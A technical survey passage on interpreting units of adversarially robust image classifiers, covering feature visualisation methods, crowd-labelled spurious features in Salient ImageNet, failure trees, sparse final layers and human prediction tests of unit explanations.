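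If one wave is ten times weaker than another in photographs, plain gradient ascent changes it a hundred times more slowly. Olah and colleagues point out that this difference in speed affects which maximum the ascent reaches, but not where the maxima are. They treat colour in a similar way, since red, green and blue values rise and fall together in photographs.

A typical implementation combines the last two remedies:

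```
c = small random numbers, one per wave and colour
repeat T times:
    x = image whose wave k has strength s_k * c_k
    x_t = x, randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled
    c = c + eta * gradient of a_j(x_t) with respect to c
return the image made from c
```

The strongest remedy is a learned image prior, which involves training a generator on photographs and searching only among the images it can produce. The results look like photographs, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which parts came from the network under study and which from the prior.

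### Structure that the remedy supplies

Suppose a unit responds only to a duck's head, and the generator learned from photographs in which ducks nearly always sit on water. The image that maximises the unit will probably contain water, and a viewer may conclude that the network relies on it. This error is especially harmful when the viewer is looking for spurious features. A penalty can cause the opposite error by removing details that the unit does respond to, such as wires. Engstrom and colleagues raise both objections, and argue that once the search uses information about what looks natural, the effects of that information are hard to separate from those of the model.

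They wanted to know whether a robust network needs any of these techniques. They compared a ResNet-50 trained against $\ell_2$ attacks of radius 3 with a standard ResNet-50 and a standard VGG16, an older convolutional network reputed to give better visualisations. Most of their published pictures come from Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog", "bird" and "insect".

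| Network (Restricted ImageNet) | Clean accuracy (%) | Attacked at radius 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard VGG16 | 98.2 | 2.2 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 98.0 | 4.7 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 92.4 | 81.9 |

The robust network pays only about 6 points of accuracy here, against 18 on full ImageNet, where the researchers nonetheless report nearly identical visualisations.

They then maximised the activation of single units in the penultimate layer without a penalty, random transformations or an image prior. As in their feature attacks, the robust network's images showed recognisable features, while the standard networks' images were mostly meaningless, even though their units' activations were easy to increase. Random shifts and rotations improved the VGG16 images, but the researchers still judged them much worse than the images the robust network produced without these transformations.

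A standard network may give a poor picture because the method missed the unit's feature, or because the unit has no single feature to find. Engstrom and colleagues quote Olah and colleagues as saying that units in the penultimate layer of GoogLeNet, a standard network, don't seem to correspond to particularly meaningful ideas. If that is right, no change to the method could produce a clear picture of those units, and part of the robust network's advantage comes from its units rather than its gradients.

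All the evidence about single units consists of examples. Many of the published pictures show randomly chosen units, so selection is not a serious worry. For two random units, the researchers also compared the generated image with the three test images that activated the unit most and the three that activated it least, and the generated feature was visible in the top three. But they didn't count how many of the 2,048 units gave a recognisable image, and no independent viewers rated the pictures. Besides accuracy, they measured how hard it is to match all the activations of another photograph. Images built to match a robust network's activations resembled their targets even when the targets came from outside the training classes, as kaleidoscope patterns did. This supports the idea that the layer as a whole carries general visual information, but it doesn't show that each unit has a readable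 meaning.

Engstrom and colleagues describe their images as free of priors, but they call robustness a prior in their paper's title. Both descriptions are fair. Adversarial training builds a bias toward visible structure into the weights, so the image is generated from the same network that classifies photographs. A penalty applied during generation changes only the image. An image generated from a robust network without such a penalty is therefore more faithful to that network, but it is not direct evidence about a standard network.

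### Early and late layers

Engstrom and colleagues visualised only the penultimate layer, where robust training probably helps most. A unit at the end of a ResNet-50's first stage depends on a square of 35 by 35 pixels, or 3,675 pixel values, while one in the last stage can depend on all 150,528. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, changing every pixel value by 0.005 could raise the late unit's activation by about $750m$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight, but the early unit's by only about $18m$. This comparison is rough because $m$ will differ between the two units, but it suggests that static can raise a late unit's activation far more. Early units also tend to respond to simple features such as edges and colours, which plain ascent is more likely to find. The pictures from robust and standard networks should therefore differ less in early layers than in late ones.

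### Newer methods for standard networks

Recent work has concentrated on getting better images from standard networks. Magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO), introduced by Fel and colleagues in 2023, treats an image as a sum of waves. It fixes the strength of each wave at the value typical of photographs and optimises only the phases, which determine where the crests fall. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) applies MACO to the summed activations of the units that contribute to a prediction, and claims that the constraint keeps the image within the distribution of natural images. This claim seems too strong, because scrambling a photograph's phases turns it into something like clouds without changing the strength of any wave. The constraint prevents excessive fine detail but still allows unnatural shapes.

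*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches activation distributions instead of maximising the unit's activation. It collects training patches that strongly activate the unit, records the distributions of activations in several earlier layers on those patches, and adjusts the generated image until its activations follow the same distributions. Suppose a channel takes the values 0, 0, 1 and 8 on a reference patch and 9, 8, 7 and 0 on the generated image. The method pairs values by rank, so the 9 gets a target of 8, the 8 a target of 1, and the 7 a target of 0. This keeps one strong response and removes repeated ones, such as those from a crowd of wheels.

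Matching can also copy things that only accompany the feature, such as the grass around a bird when the unit responds to its beak. To limit this, Görgün and colleagues weight each activation by its relevance to the unit. They calculate relevance by passing the unit's activation back through the network and dividing it among the earlier units that produced it. They compared the method with a Fourier parametrisation, MACO and DeepInversion on five networks, including a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers (networks that process an image as a set of patches). The older methods often produced repetitive patterns, while the new one gave cleaner pictures of whole objects, but all of them had trouble with complex spatial arrangements. Generating an image for a unit inside the network takes 2 to 3 minutes, so 2,048 units would take roughly 85 hours.

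Whether this removes the advantage of robust models is still open, because none of the five networks was robust. The gap in how readable the images look has probably narrowed. But Görgün and colleagues get part of their clarity from reference photographs. If an image is derived from the patches that activate a unit most, its agreement with the top-activating images is not independent evidence. Plain ascent on a robust network doesn't use those photographs, so if it produces water and the top-activating images also contain water, the agreement is independent evidence that the unit responds to water.

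### Looking for a second meaning

One image shows one way to activate the unit. Running the ascent from several random starts is the obvious precaution, but it can fail, because every start may lead to whichever feature is easiest to build. Olah and colleagues therefore generate several images together and reward them for differing. For each image they compute a matrix $G$ from a layer's activations, with one entry for every pair of channels $i$ and $k$:

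$$G_{ik} = \sum_{\text{positions } p} A_i(p)\,A_k(p)$$

Here $A_i(p)$ is the value of channel $i$ at position $p$. An entry is large when two channels are active in the same places, so the matrix describes textures and combinations of parts regardless of where they are. Writing each matrix as a list of numbers $v$, the diversity term is

$$C = -\sum_{a}\sum_{b \ne a} \frac{v_a \cdot v_b}{\|v_a\|\,\|v_b\|},$$

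summed over pairs of images $a$ and $b$. Each fraction is 1 for two images with the same combinations and 0 for two with nothing in common. The ascent maximises the unit's activation on all the images plus a multiple of $C$.

In one example, a single image suggested that a unit responded to the top of a dog's head, since it showed eyes and downward curves. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one curved upwards, but all of them showed fur. The dataset images that activated the unit broadly confirmed that it responded to fur, and one of them showed a spoon with a fur-like texture. For another unit, the same procedure produced cats, foxes and cars, as expected of a polysemantic unit. The diversity term can also introduce features unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes, so a second meaning that appears only when the term has a large weight needs checking against photographs.

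Top-activating images from a dataset show the variety of inputs that activate a unit, and the dataset also contains images that activate it only moderately. However, features occur together in these images, which makes it hard to tell which one the unit responds to. If the top images all show ducks on water and the generated images show only ripples, the unit is more likely to respond to water than to ducks. If the generated images contain something absent from every top image, gradient ascent has probably pushed the unit outside its normal working range. With a robust network, it is sensible to start with plain gradient ascent and add random shifts only if the result is noisy. Features that appear only after such a remedy is added are weaker evidence of what the unit detects.

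### Whether the network treats these images like photographs

A generated image is useful only if it activates the unit for the same reasons that photographs do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes*, using Inception-V1, also known as GoogLeNet. They generated images to maximise the scores of ten ImageNet classes, because it is known what a class score should respond to, and compared the activations in every earlier layer with those that photographs produce. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

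Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the generated images scored near 0, and the score rose only in the last third. A score of 0 means that the activations for a generated cat were no more similar to those for photographs of cats than to those for photographs of aeroplanes. The images' unusual look doesn't seem to fully explain the low scores, because photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes still activated units much as other photographs of the same kind of object did, except in the last few layers. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations don't explain how networks process natural images.

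Geirhos and colleagues found strong evidence, but only for one standard network and one method of generating images. A generated image might still show the right feature even if the network processes it differently from natural images, but it would then be only a clue to what the unit detects. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the method to explore and confirming what it suggests by other means. Repeating their check on a robust ResNet-50 would directly test whether robust training makes the images more faithful as well as more attractive.

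They also prove that knowing a function's highest and lowest points, which is all an ideal visualisation provides, can't guarantee useful predictions elsewhere. For a general neural network, a user who knows only these points can't even be sure whether the activation on a new image is nearer the maximum or the minimum. One exception is a function that is known to change slowly, and robust training pushes networks in that direction, but the exception is narrow in practice. If a unit reaches 8 on the generated image, has a minimum of 0, and has a gradient no longer than 0.1 anywhere, its activation must stay above the midpoint of 4 on every image within a distance of 40. Two unrelated photographs are typically about 120 apart, so the guarantee probably wouldn't reach any real photograph. The theorem concerns the worst case, though, and real units may be far more predictable.

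### Networks altered to mislead

Someone who controls a network can make the pictures arbitrary. Geirhos and colleagues did this by adding a detector $E$ that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for generated images. Take a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts. With a large constant $k$, the new unit is

$$A = \max(0,\ F - k(1-E)) + \max(0,\ D - kE).$$

When the input is a photograph, the second term is zero and $A$ equals $F$, so the unit responds to feathers. During activation maximisation, the first term is zero and $A$ equals $D$, so the resulting image shows a doughnut. The detector can easily distinguish the two cases because the ascent begins in noise and never produces an image that looks like a photograph. It was right 99.49% of the time, and replacing the visualisations of the whole last layer lowered Inception-V1's accuracy only from 69.1% to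 68.7%.

Another version, which needs no detector, adds filters that stay at zero on all natural images and switch on only when a unit's activation rises well above its natural range, as it does during activation maximisation. In a standard ResNet-50, this made the maximising images for all 512 units of one layer nearly identical, with no change in accuracy.

Both tricks also worked on a robust ResNet-50 trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of radius 4/255. The detector built for the standard network recognised the robust network's generated images 99.19% of the time. The silent filters needed an adjustment because activations on generated and natural images were closer together in the robust network, and some photographs activated a unit slightly more than its generated image did. With the filters set to switch on above the 99th percentile of natural activations, accuracy fell from 63.92%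 to 63.78%. Robust training therefore did not protect the network against this deliberate tampering. The narrower gap still helps someone studying a network that hasn't been tampered with, because the generated images activate units at levels closer to those produced by natural images.

Comparing the pictures with top-activating photographs would expose these particular tricks, but the choice of photographs can be manipulated too. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, retrained a network to keep its predictions the same while lowering each unit's activation on the ten images that had activated it most. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, other images replaced all the original top images shown in the paper, and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point to 56.2%.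 They also got chosen decoy images into the top set. A unit's old behaviour could have moved to a neighbouring unit, so they devised measures to check for that.

Their main experiments used natural rather than generated images, on AlexNet and EfficientNet without adversarial training, so it is still unknown how easily a robust network's top images could be changed. If a network comes from an untrusted source, a unit's top natural images and its generated images are not sufficient evidence, even when they agree. Measuring the unit's response to new photographs chosen by someone else is harder to defeat, because whoever altered the network can't prepare for images they haven't seen.

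## Naming the feature and using the name to find model errors

Someone must decide what top-activating images, activation maps and generated pictures show before they can help to find a classifier's errors. For *Salient ImageNet*, crowd workers judged 1,160 unit-class pairs, which covered the five units with the highest importance scores for each of 232 ImageNet classes. The researchers favoured classes on which a standard or a robust ResNet-50 did especially well or badly, so the 232 are not a random sample.

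### What the workers saw and decided

One panel of each task showed five images that strongly activated the unit, each with its activation map and a feature attack. The other described the class with its names, a definition, Wikipedia links and three example photographs. Five workers did each task. Each decided whether the highlighted region was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, then rated their confidence and gave a reason. The unit counted as "core" for that class if most of them chose the main object, and as "spurious" otherwise.

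The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs spurious, spread over 93 classes. All five units were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) repeated the procedure on ImageNet's other 768 classes, which added 3,840 pairs, 468 of them spurious. They report 630 spurious pairs among the combined 5,000, two more than the sum of the separate counts.

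A narrow majority of workers can decide whether a unit counts as spurious for a class. In one example from Wang and colleagues, three of the five workers placed a unit's region outside the "Alpine ibex", two of those three describing it as a mountain, while the other two thought it was on the animal. The unit counts as spurious for that class, just as if all five had agreed. Anyone reusing the labels could keep only the unit-class pairs on which at least four workers agreed.

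The vote also doesn't name the unit, since "background" could mean water, ripples or the colour blue. The name comes from the workers' written reasons or from researchers looking at the same pictures. In an earlier study, Singla and colleagues asked workers to describe units of a robust ResNet-50. For more than 800 of 1,200 visualisations, the average ratings for ease and confidence were both above 3 out of 5. These ratings measure how sure the workers felt, but workers can feel sure and still give different descriptions.

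### The dog's limbs

In its first trials with workers, *Salient ImageNet* defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the object's label. Workers then called limbs spurious for the class "dog", because a dog is still recognisable without them. Most objects have several recognisable parts, so almost any single part could be called spurious under this definition. The final version instead asked whether the feature is part of the object, which makes a dog's limbs core.

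The final wording is easier to apply, but it concerns the object, not the classifier. A core feature can still cause errors if the classifier relies on it too much. Singla and colleagues call such features "overemphasized". One of their examples is the purse buckle, which is part of the purse, but the standard model made more mistakes on purses without a buckle.

Each unit is labeled core or spurious for a particular class. Wang and colleagues show a unit that responds to flowers, which is core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly". They found that 63.8% of the spurious features were also core for some other class. Deleting every unit that is spurious for some class would therefore reduce accuracy on many other classes.

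### Whether the label holds on other images

Each spurious label was based on only five images, so the researchers checked whether it also applied to more of the class. They took the 65 images that most activated the unit among training images with the class label. In new tasks, they asked workers to compare the five images with the highest activations in this set to the five with the lowest. For 152 of the 160 spurious pairs (95%), most workers said the maps highlighted the same feature in both groups.

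A class has about 1,300 training images, so all 65, even the five "lowest", are in roughly the top 5% by activation. The check therefore gives no information about moderate activations, where a unit with a second meaning might respond to something else. It also leaves out images from other classes.

A later check covered all 5,000 pairs and extended to the top 260 images, or 20% of the class. Workers compared 15 images in three groups, and 95.3% of the pairs passed. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) reports that 96.5% of core pairs passed but only 86.8% of spurious ones, so 83 of the 630 spurious pairs failed. The overall figure mostly reflects the core pairs, which are far more numerous. The two papers give different passing rules, a majority of the five workers in one and at least four in the other, but both report 4,763 passes.

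The workers in all these studies looked only at units of a robust network, with no units of a standard network in the same format for comparison, so the high agreement isn't evidence of how much robust training helped.

### Replacing the workers with a program

Wang and colleagues propose automating the judgement with a segmentation model, which would outline the class object in each image. If most of a unit's activation map fell outside the outline, the program would mark the unit as spurious. This would take little effort, but it would probably fail on the cougar behind wires. The wires cross the animal's body, so the map of a unit that responds to them is largely inside the outline, and the program would mark the unit as core.

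Another of their proposals doesn't use units. A person lists possible spurious features in words, and a vision-language model such as CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, ranks each class's photographs by their similarity to each phrase. A phrase can be dropped if the classifier is no less accurate on the photographs that match it least. Every feature has a name from the start, but this method can only find features that someone thought to list, whereas robust units can suggest features nobody expected.

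### Using the labels to test a standard model

The labels help find errors when they guide tests of another classifier. *Salient ImageNet* used each robust unit's activation map to choose where to add noise to the 65 images, then measured how far a standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell. The ResNet-50 was about 95% accurate on the training images of the class "drake".

| Robust unit | Workers' label | Fall in accuracy (points) | Average $\ell_2$ norm of the noise |
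|---|---|---|---|
| 736 | Core | 0.0 | 28.9 |
| 1113 | Core | 1.5 | 36.6 |
| 1339 | Core | 4.6 | 32.9 |
| 925 | Spurious | 41.5 | 47.5 |
| 341 | Spurious | 46.2 | 55.2 |

Mild noise on the spurious regions, which include water, lowered accuracy on the 65 images by 41.5 points (27 fewer correct answers), while mild noise on the core regions, which include the bird's head, lowered it by only 4.6 points (three fewer).

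The noise had the same strength setting in every row ($\sigma = 0.25$), but the spurious regions received more of it in total because their activation maps were larger or brighter. The researchers therefore also tested the core regions with more noise, raising its norm to between 55 and 60. Accuracy fell by 7.7 points for unit 736 and 16.9 points for each of the other two. These drops are much smaller than those for the spurious regions, so the finding for "drake" still holds.

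For some other classes, which region matters more depends on how the noise is scaled. At the same setting, accuracy on "house finch" fell by 3.1 points with noise on a core region and 24.6 with noise on a spurious one. When the noise on the core region had the same norm as the noise on the spurious region, about 49.5, accuracy fell by 60.0 points for the core region. The order also reversed for "bulbul", "coucal" and "jacamar". Matching the norms concentrates stronger noise in a smaller area, which could wipe out a bird's head that milder noise leaves visible. Both comparisons are biased, so a result that holds under both, like the one for "drake", is much safer.

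This matters for the study's count of 34 classes in which noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. The count uses the same noise setting throughout and includes "house finch", "bulbul", "coucal" and "jacamar". Across all the classes tested, noise on spurious regions lowered accuracy about as much as noise on core regions in each of four standard models.

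Classes that share a spurious unit can also differ widely in how much accuracy the model loses when noise is added to the unit's region. Unit 925 is spurious for several classes, and noise on its region lowered the standard model's accuracy by 41.5 points for "drake", 27.7 for "hippopotamus", 4.6 for "black swan" and 3.1 for "American coot". Finding the unit therefore shows which feature to test, but the test has to be run for each class.

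### Why this doesn't reveal a matching unit

The robust unit serves only to select the images and mark the region. The standard model receives only the altered pixels. If its accuracy falls, its predictions depended on those pixels being intact, but the drop does not show how the model represents them.

If water adds 2 to the standard model's logit for "drake", one water unit could contribute all of it, or 200 units that respond mainly to other things could contribute 0.01 each. Removing the water would lower the logit by 2 in both cases, so the noise test can't distinguish them. For the same reason, Singla and colleagues suggest treating robust units as detectors of attributes of the data when using them to inspect a different model. Finding a water unit in the standard model would require measuring that model's activations on photographs with and without water.

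Even the model's dependence on water is less certain than its dependence on the region marked by the map. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi point out that core and spurious maps can overlap, and show a spurious map that covers much of the object as well as the background. Because noise placed with such a map also damages the object, they enlarged the core region and treated everything outside it as spurious.

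They also corrected for the fact that some models tolerate noise better than others. Let $A_C$ be a model's accuracy with noise outside the core region, $A_S$ its accuracy with noise on the core region, and $\bar a$ the average of the two. Their relative core sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{A_C - A_S}{2\min(\bar a,\ 1-\bar a)},$$

which divides the gap by the largest gap possible at that average. Accuracies of 60% and 40% give 0.2, while 90% and 70% give 0.5, although the gap is 20 points in both cases. Among 42 models, convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and transformers 0.23. Adversarial training lowered the average for ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38, so robust networks seem to depend somewhat more on surroundings than standard ones do. As a tool for finding spurious features this may even help, but it means that some features found in a robust network may matter less to a standard one.

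### Natural photographs in place of noise

Noisy patches are unlike anything most classifiers saw in training. Wang and colleagues avoid them by using robust units to sort ordinary photographs. For a class $c$ with spurious units $\mathcal{S}(c)$, they define the spuriosity of an image $x$ as

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}(c)|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{S}(c)} \frac{a_j(x)-\mu_{jc}}{\sigma_{jc}},$$

where $\mu_{jc}$ and $\sigma_{jc}$ are the mean and standard deviation of unit $j$'s activation over the class. If "otter" had a single spurious unit, for water, with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4, a photograph with an activation of 1.6 would score 2. Otters in water end up at the top of the ranking and otters on land at the bottom.

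The "spurious gap" is a model's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked validation images of a class minus its accuracy on the ten lowest. The researchers measured it for 89 models on the 357 classes with at least one spurious unit. Every model was less accurate on the low-ranked images, by 10 to 30 points on average. Classes with larger gaps in one model also tended to have larger gaps in the others, with an average correlation of 0.69. The researchers conclude that the training data determines these biases much more than the training method does.

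Part of the correlation may have another explanation. Every model was tested on images selected using the same ranking, and photographs without the usual background may also be harder in other ways. An otter on land might be further from the camera or partly hidden by grass. Every model would then do worse on the same classes, whether or not it relied on water. In addition, the crowd check covered only the top 20% of each class, so the evidence that low-ranked images lack the feature comes mainly from looking at examples.

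The noise test and the ranking can give conflicting results for the same model. In the noise test, versions of CLIP used without further training on ImageNet had the lowest relative core sensitivity, which suggests they rely heavily on surroundings. But in the ranking test, they did better on low-ranked images than expected from their accuracy on high-ranked ones. Wang and colleagues argue that noise is a poor basis for comparing models because some were trained with noisy images. That objection is reasonable, and the relative score only partly corrects for it.

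Some accuracy gaps are negative. For "car wheel", models were 54.2 points less accurate on the highest-ranked photographs than on the lowest-ranked ones. The spurious feature for this class is the body of the car, which is a core feature of several car classes, so a model that predicts a type of car is arguably right. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the highly ranked validation images contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the low-ranked ones. A negative gap may therefore come from faulty labels, which are worth checking for before anyone changes the model.

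The researchers also used the ranking to try to repair five models. They retrained only the final layer of each, using the 100 lowest-ranked training images from each of the 357 classes. This reduced the gap by 10 to 20 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on randomly chosen images from the same classes didn't close the gap.

For a new dataset, one can keep a robust ImageNet network fixed and train only a new final layer. This takes minutes, whereas adversarial training on a small dataset may not be practical. On face photographs labelled by hair colour, this method revealed a unit that responded to faces rather than hair, and skin colour differed between the unit's highest- and lowest-ranked images.

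### Failure trees

The methods above look for features the model may rely on for a given class. Singla and colleagues instead start with the model's errors and describe them with a small decision tree. Each branch compares one robust unit's activation with a threshold chosen to separate the model's errors from its correct answers. They limit the tree to three levels because people have trouble following a larger one. A group of images at the end of a branch counts as a failure mode if its error rate is at least 10 percentage points above the average and it contains more than 20% of the errors.

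One can grow a decision tree from all images with a given label to study what the model misses, or from those with a given prediction to study its false alarms. Of the training images that a standard ResNet-50 classified as "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed of dog, 20.9% were something else. The error rate was 31.8% among the subset of these images for which the activation of a unit that appeared to respond to dog collars was below 1.378. These figures imply that this subset contains 30% of the images and 46% of the errors.

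Low collar activation could go with errors even if the model ignored collars, because some of the images it mistakes for ridgebacks may show animals that rarely wear collars. Singla and colleagues therefore describe the relation as a correlation. Painting out the collars in photos of real ridgebacks and running the model again would directly test whether it uses collars to recognise the breed.

To score a whole tree, they average the error rates of its groups, weighting each group by its share of the errors. The ridgeback tree scores $0.318 \times 0.456 + 0.163 \times 0.544 = 0.234$, compared with 0.209 without the split. They report that deeper trees score better, but this is weak evidence for depth because splitting a group can't lower the score. The score is the sum of $e^2/n$ over the groups, divided by the total number of errors, where $e$ is the number of errors in a group and $n$ is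 the number of images. If a group of 100 images with 20 errors is split into two groups of 50 with 15 and 5 errors, its part of the sum rises from $400/100 = 4$ to $225/50 + 25/50 = 5$. Splitting the errors evenly leaves it at 4. Even a meaningless split therefore tends to raise the score slightly. Checking whether a deep tree's groups still have high error rates on new images would be a better test.

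Fourteen practitioners tried the method, and their most common response to a failure mode was to collect more data. One participant saw a unit that looked like a hair detector and said the model shouldn't use it for seat belts.

### Fewer units per class

Inspecting five units per class leaves out much of what the final layer uses. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replace that layer with one in which most weights are zero. They keep the rest of the network fixed and fit new weights $\beta$ with the penalty

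$$\lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\|\beta\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\beta\|_1\right],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the overall strength and $\alpha$ the share of the $\ell_1$ part, which produces the zeros. On ImageNet, 20 to 30 units per class are enough to keep most of the accuracy. The table compares the ordinary (dense) layer with the sparse one when each class can use all its units, only the ten with the largest weights, or only the others.

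| ResNet-50 and final layer | All units (%) | Ten largest (%) | The others (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, dense | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| Standard, sparse | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
| Robust, dense | 61.2 | 29.0 | 34.7 |
| Robust, sparse | 60.0 | 45.8 | 19.8 |

With only the ten largest weights per class, the robust network's dense layer reaches 29.0% accuracy, which is lower than its accuracy with those ten removed. *Salient ImageNet* ranks units by weight times average activation, so these figures don't apply to it exactly, but they suggest that its five units per class miss many features. The sparse layer is easier to summarise, but its ten largest weights still give accuracy well below that of the full layer.

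Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could use the selected units. Annotators saw pictures and weights for five units of an unnamed class, then chose which of three photographs matched best. An answer was correct if the model gave that photograph the highest probability for the class. Annotators were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one, compared with 33.3% for guessing. People can evidently learn something useful from a few units when those units largely determine the prediction.

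The sparse layer makes a new classifier, whose errors may differ from the original's. The layer also describes only the network it is attached to, so someone who chooses robust units because they are readable is debugging a robust classifier rather than a standard one.

### Directions across several units

A spurious feature may be spread over several units even in a robust network. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, therefore look for directions, which are weighted mixtures of units. For each training image of class $k$, they list every unit's contribution to the class's logit, $\psi_k(x)_j = w_{kj}a_j(x)$. Principal component analysis then finds the directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ along which these lists vary most within the class. Direction $l$ contributes

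$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\,\big\langle \psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k,\ v_l\big\rangle$$

to the logit, where $\bar\psi_k$ is the average list. Suppose a bird feeder raises one unit's contribution to "hummingbird" by 0.3 and another's by 0.4. With $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the inner product is 0.5 and the sum of the weights is 1.4, so the direction contributes 0.7, the full effect of both units.

For each of 128 directions per class, the researchers started from a plain grey image and altered it to maximise $\alpha_l$. They kept the ten directions whose images the robust model most confidently assigned to the class. A machine-learning researcher then inspected these images alongside top-activating photographs and maps, which took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious directions remained in 233 classes. This is much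 less work than collecting five votes on every unit, but it relies on the judgement of two people.

The researchers then searched the web for photographs that contained the spurious feature without the object. Four ImageNet models classified pictures of feeders with no bird as "hummingbird", which shows that the feeder is enough by itself to cause the error. This is a stricter test than adding noise to the feeder, which can show that a model does worse without it. Neuhaus and colleagues call features like this harmful. However, they used the directions themselves to help find the photographs, so the results don't measure how often a randomly chosen picture of a feeder would cause the same error.

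Their repair, SpuFix, subtracts a spurious direction's contribution from the logit whenever that contribution is positive. To apply it to another classifier, they search that classifier's final layer for the direction whose contribution varies most closely with $\alpha_l$ over the training images of the class. They report that this reduces dependence on the spurious features with a negligible effect on test accuracy. The search will nearly always return some direction, so finding one is little evidence that the classifier represents the spurious feature. But if subtracting that direction's contribution stops a standard model from classifying empty feeders as hummingbirds, that is evidence that the model's penultimate layer carries information about feeders, possibly spread over many units.

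## Testing whether an explanation predicts the unit's responses

Units with clear pictures and plausible names can still respond unpredictably to new photographs. The most direct check is to show people a unit's pictures, then new photographs, and count how often they correctly predict the unit's response.

### The prediction test

In each trial, one side of the screen shows nine images that strongly activate a unit, and the other side shows nine that activate it least. Between them are two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and the participant picks the one they think activates the unit more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

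Judy Borowski and colleagues introduced this test in 2021 to find out whether generated images help people understand the units of GoogLeNet. The images helped, but top-activating photographs helped more. A follow-up study had people predict how covering part of a photograph would change a unit's activation.

A participant can succeed without knowing which feature the unit detects. If the nine strongest images all show ducks on water, and one new photograph shows a duck on water while the other shows a lorry, the right choice is obvious whether the unit responds to ducks or to water. A high score therefore shows that people can see what a unit's strongest images have in common, but it doesn't show that any particular name for the unit is correct.

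### Nine models, one of them robust

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the test to compare nine models. Seven were convolutional: GoogLeNet, DenseNet-201, WideResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B, a standard ResNet-50, a robust ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained by CLIP's method. The other two were vision transformers, one trained on ImageNet and one by CLIP's method.

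The researchers chose 84 units at random from each model, and 30 people judged each unit. Each participant did 40 real trials and five obvious ones that served as attention checks. The researchers discarded 43% of the 133,310 responses, mostly because participants failed these or other quality checks, and kept 76,000.

When the examples were photographs, all nine models scored about 80%, and most of the differences between them were not statistically significant. The paper plots the averages without listing them, but a later study quotes 83% for the standard ResNet-50 and 80% for the ImageNet transformer. By this measure, robust training did not clearly help people interpret units from top-activating photographs.

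The study could still have missed a small benefit. The researchers designed it to detect differences of 10 percentage points, the smallest they considered important in practice. In their pilot, scores had a standard deviation of 15 points. With that spread and 84 units per model, the difference between two models has a margin of error of roughly $1.96 \times 15 \times \sqrt{2/84} \approx 4.5$ points, and correcting for multiple comparisons would make it larger.

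The result was different for generated images, which the researchers made for the seven convolutional models using gradient ascent with a term that rewards variety. The robust ResNet-50 scored substantially higher than the standard one, and significantly higher than every other model except GoogLeNet. This is the best evidence that robust training makes generated images more informative as well as more attractive, because it comes from people's predictions rather than researchers' opinions of the pictures. Photographs were still far more helpful, even for the robust network.

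The comparison has two gaps that matter for interpreting robust units. First, the researchers drew a layer at random and then a unit from it. A ResNet-50 has over a hundred eligible layers, so few if any of the 84 robust units came from the penultimate layer, where most interpretation work takes place. Second, they used the same elaborate procedure to generate images for every model. Engstrom and colleagues had argued that plain gradient ascent is enough for a robust network, but no one in this study judged images made that way.

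Participants' confidence also predicted their accuracy poorly when they worked from generated images. Confident answers were more often correct than less confident ones for at most two models, compared with almost all the models when participants worked from photographs.

### What happens away from the extremes

The standard version of the test is very easy. For each unit, the researchers took the 180 training images with the highest activations as candidates for the examples, and the next 20 as the strongly activating test photographs. These test photographs therefore all came from the top 0.02% of ImageNet's training images. A description could fit all of them but wrongly predict the unit's response to nearly all other images.

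Zimmermann and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the same examples but less extreme test photographs, taken from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations and from the matching low percentiles. At the 99th percentile, about 12,800 training images activate the unit more strongly than the test photograph does, compared with fewer than 200 in the easy version.

Accuracy fell sharply at the 99th percentile and fell further at lower ones. With generated images as examples, it was already close to 50% at the 99th percentile. The researchers didn't test generated images at the lower percentiles because scores with them had been fairly low even in the easy version. The units people understood best in the easy version weren't reliably the ones they understood best in the harder versions.

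The harder test is fair even if a unit responds most strongly to one feature and moderately to another, because a name based on the top images would then be wrong for the moderate ones. To check for such a change of feature, the researchers looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found a single smooth one. That doesn't rule out a change, because two features can produce overlapping ranges of activation.

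They ran these versions only on the standard ResNet-50 and the CLIP ResNet-50, so it is unknown whether people can predict the moderate activations of robust units any better. Testing this is probably the most useful remaining experiment, because robust training could help most in this range.

### When 50% is the wrong baseline

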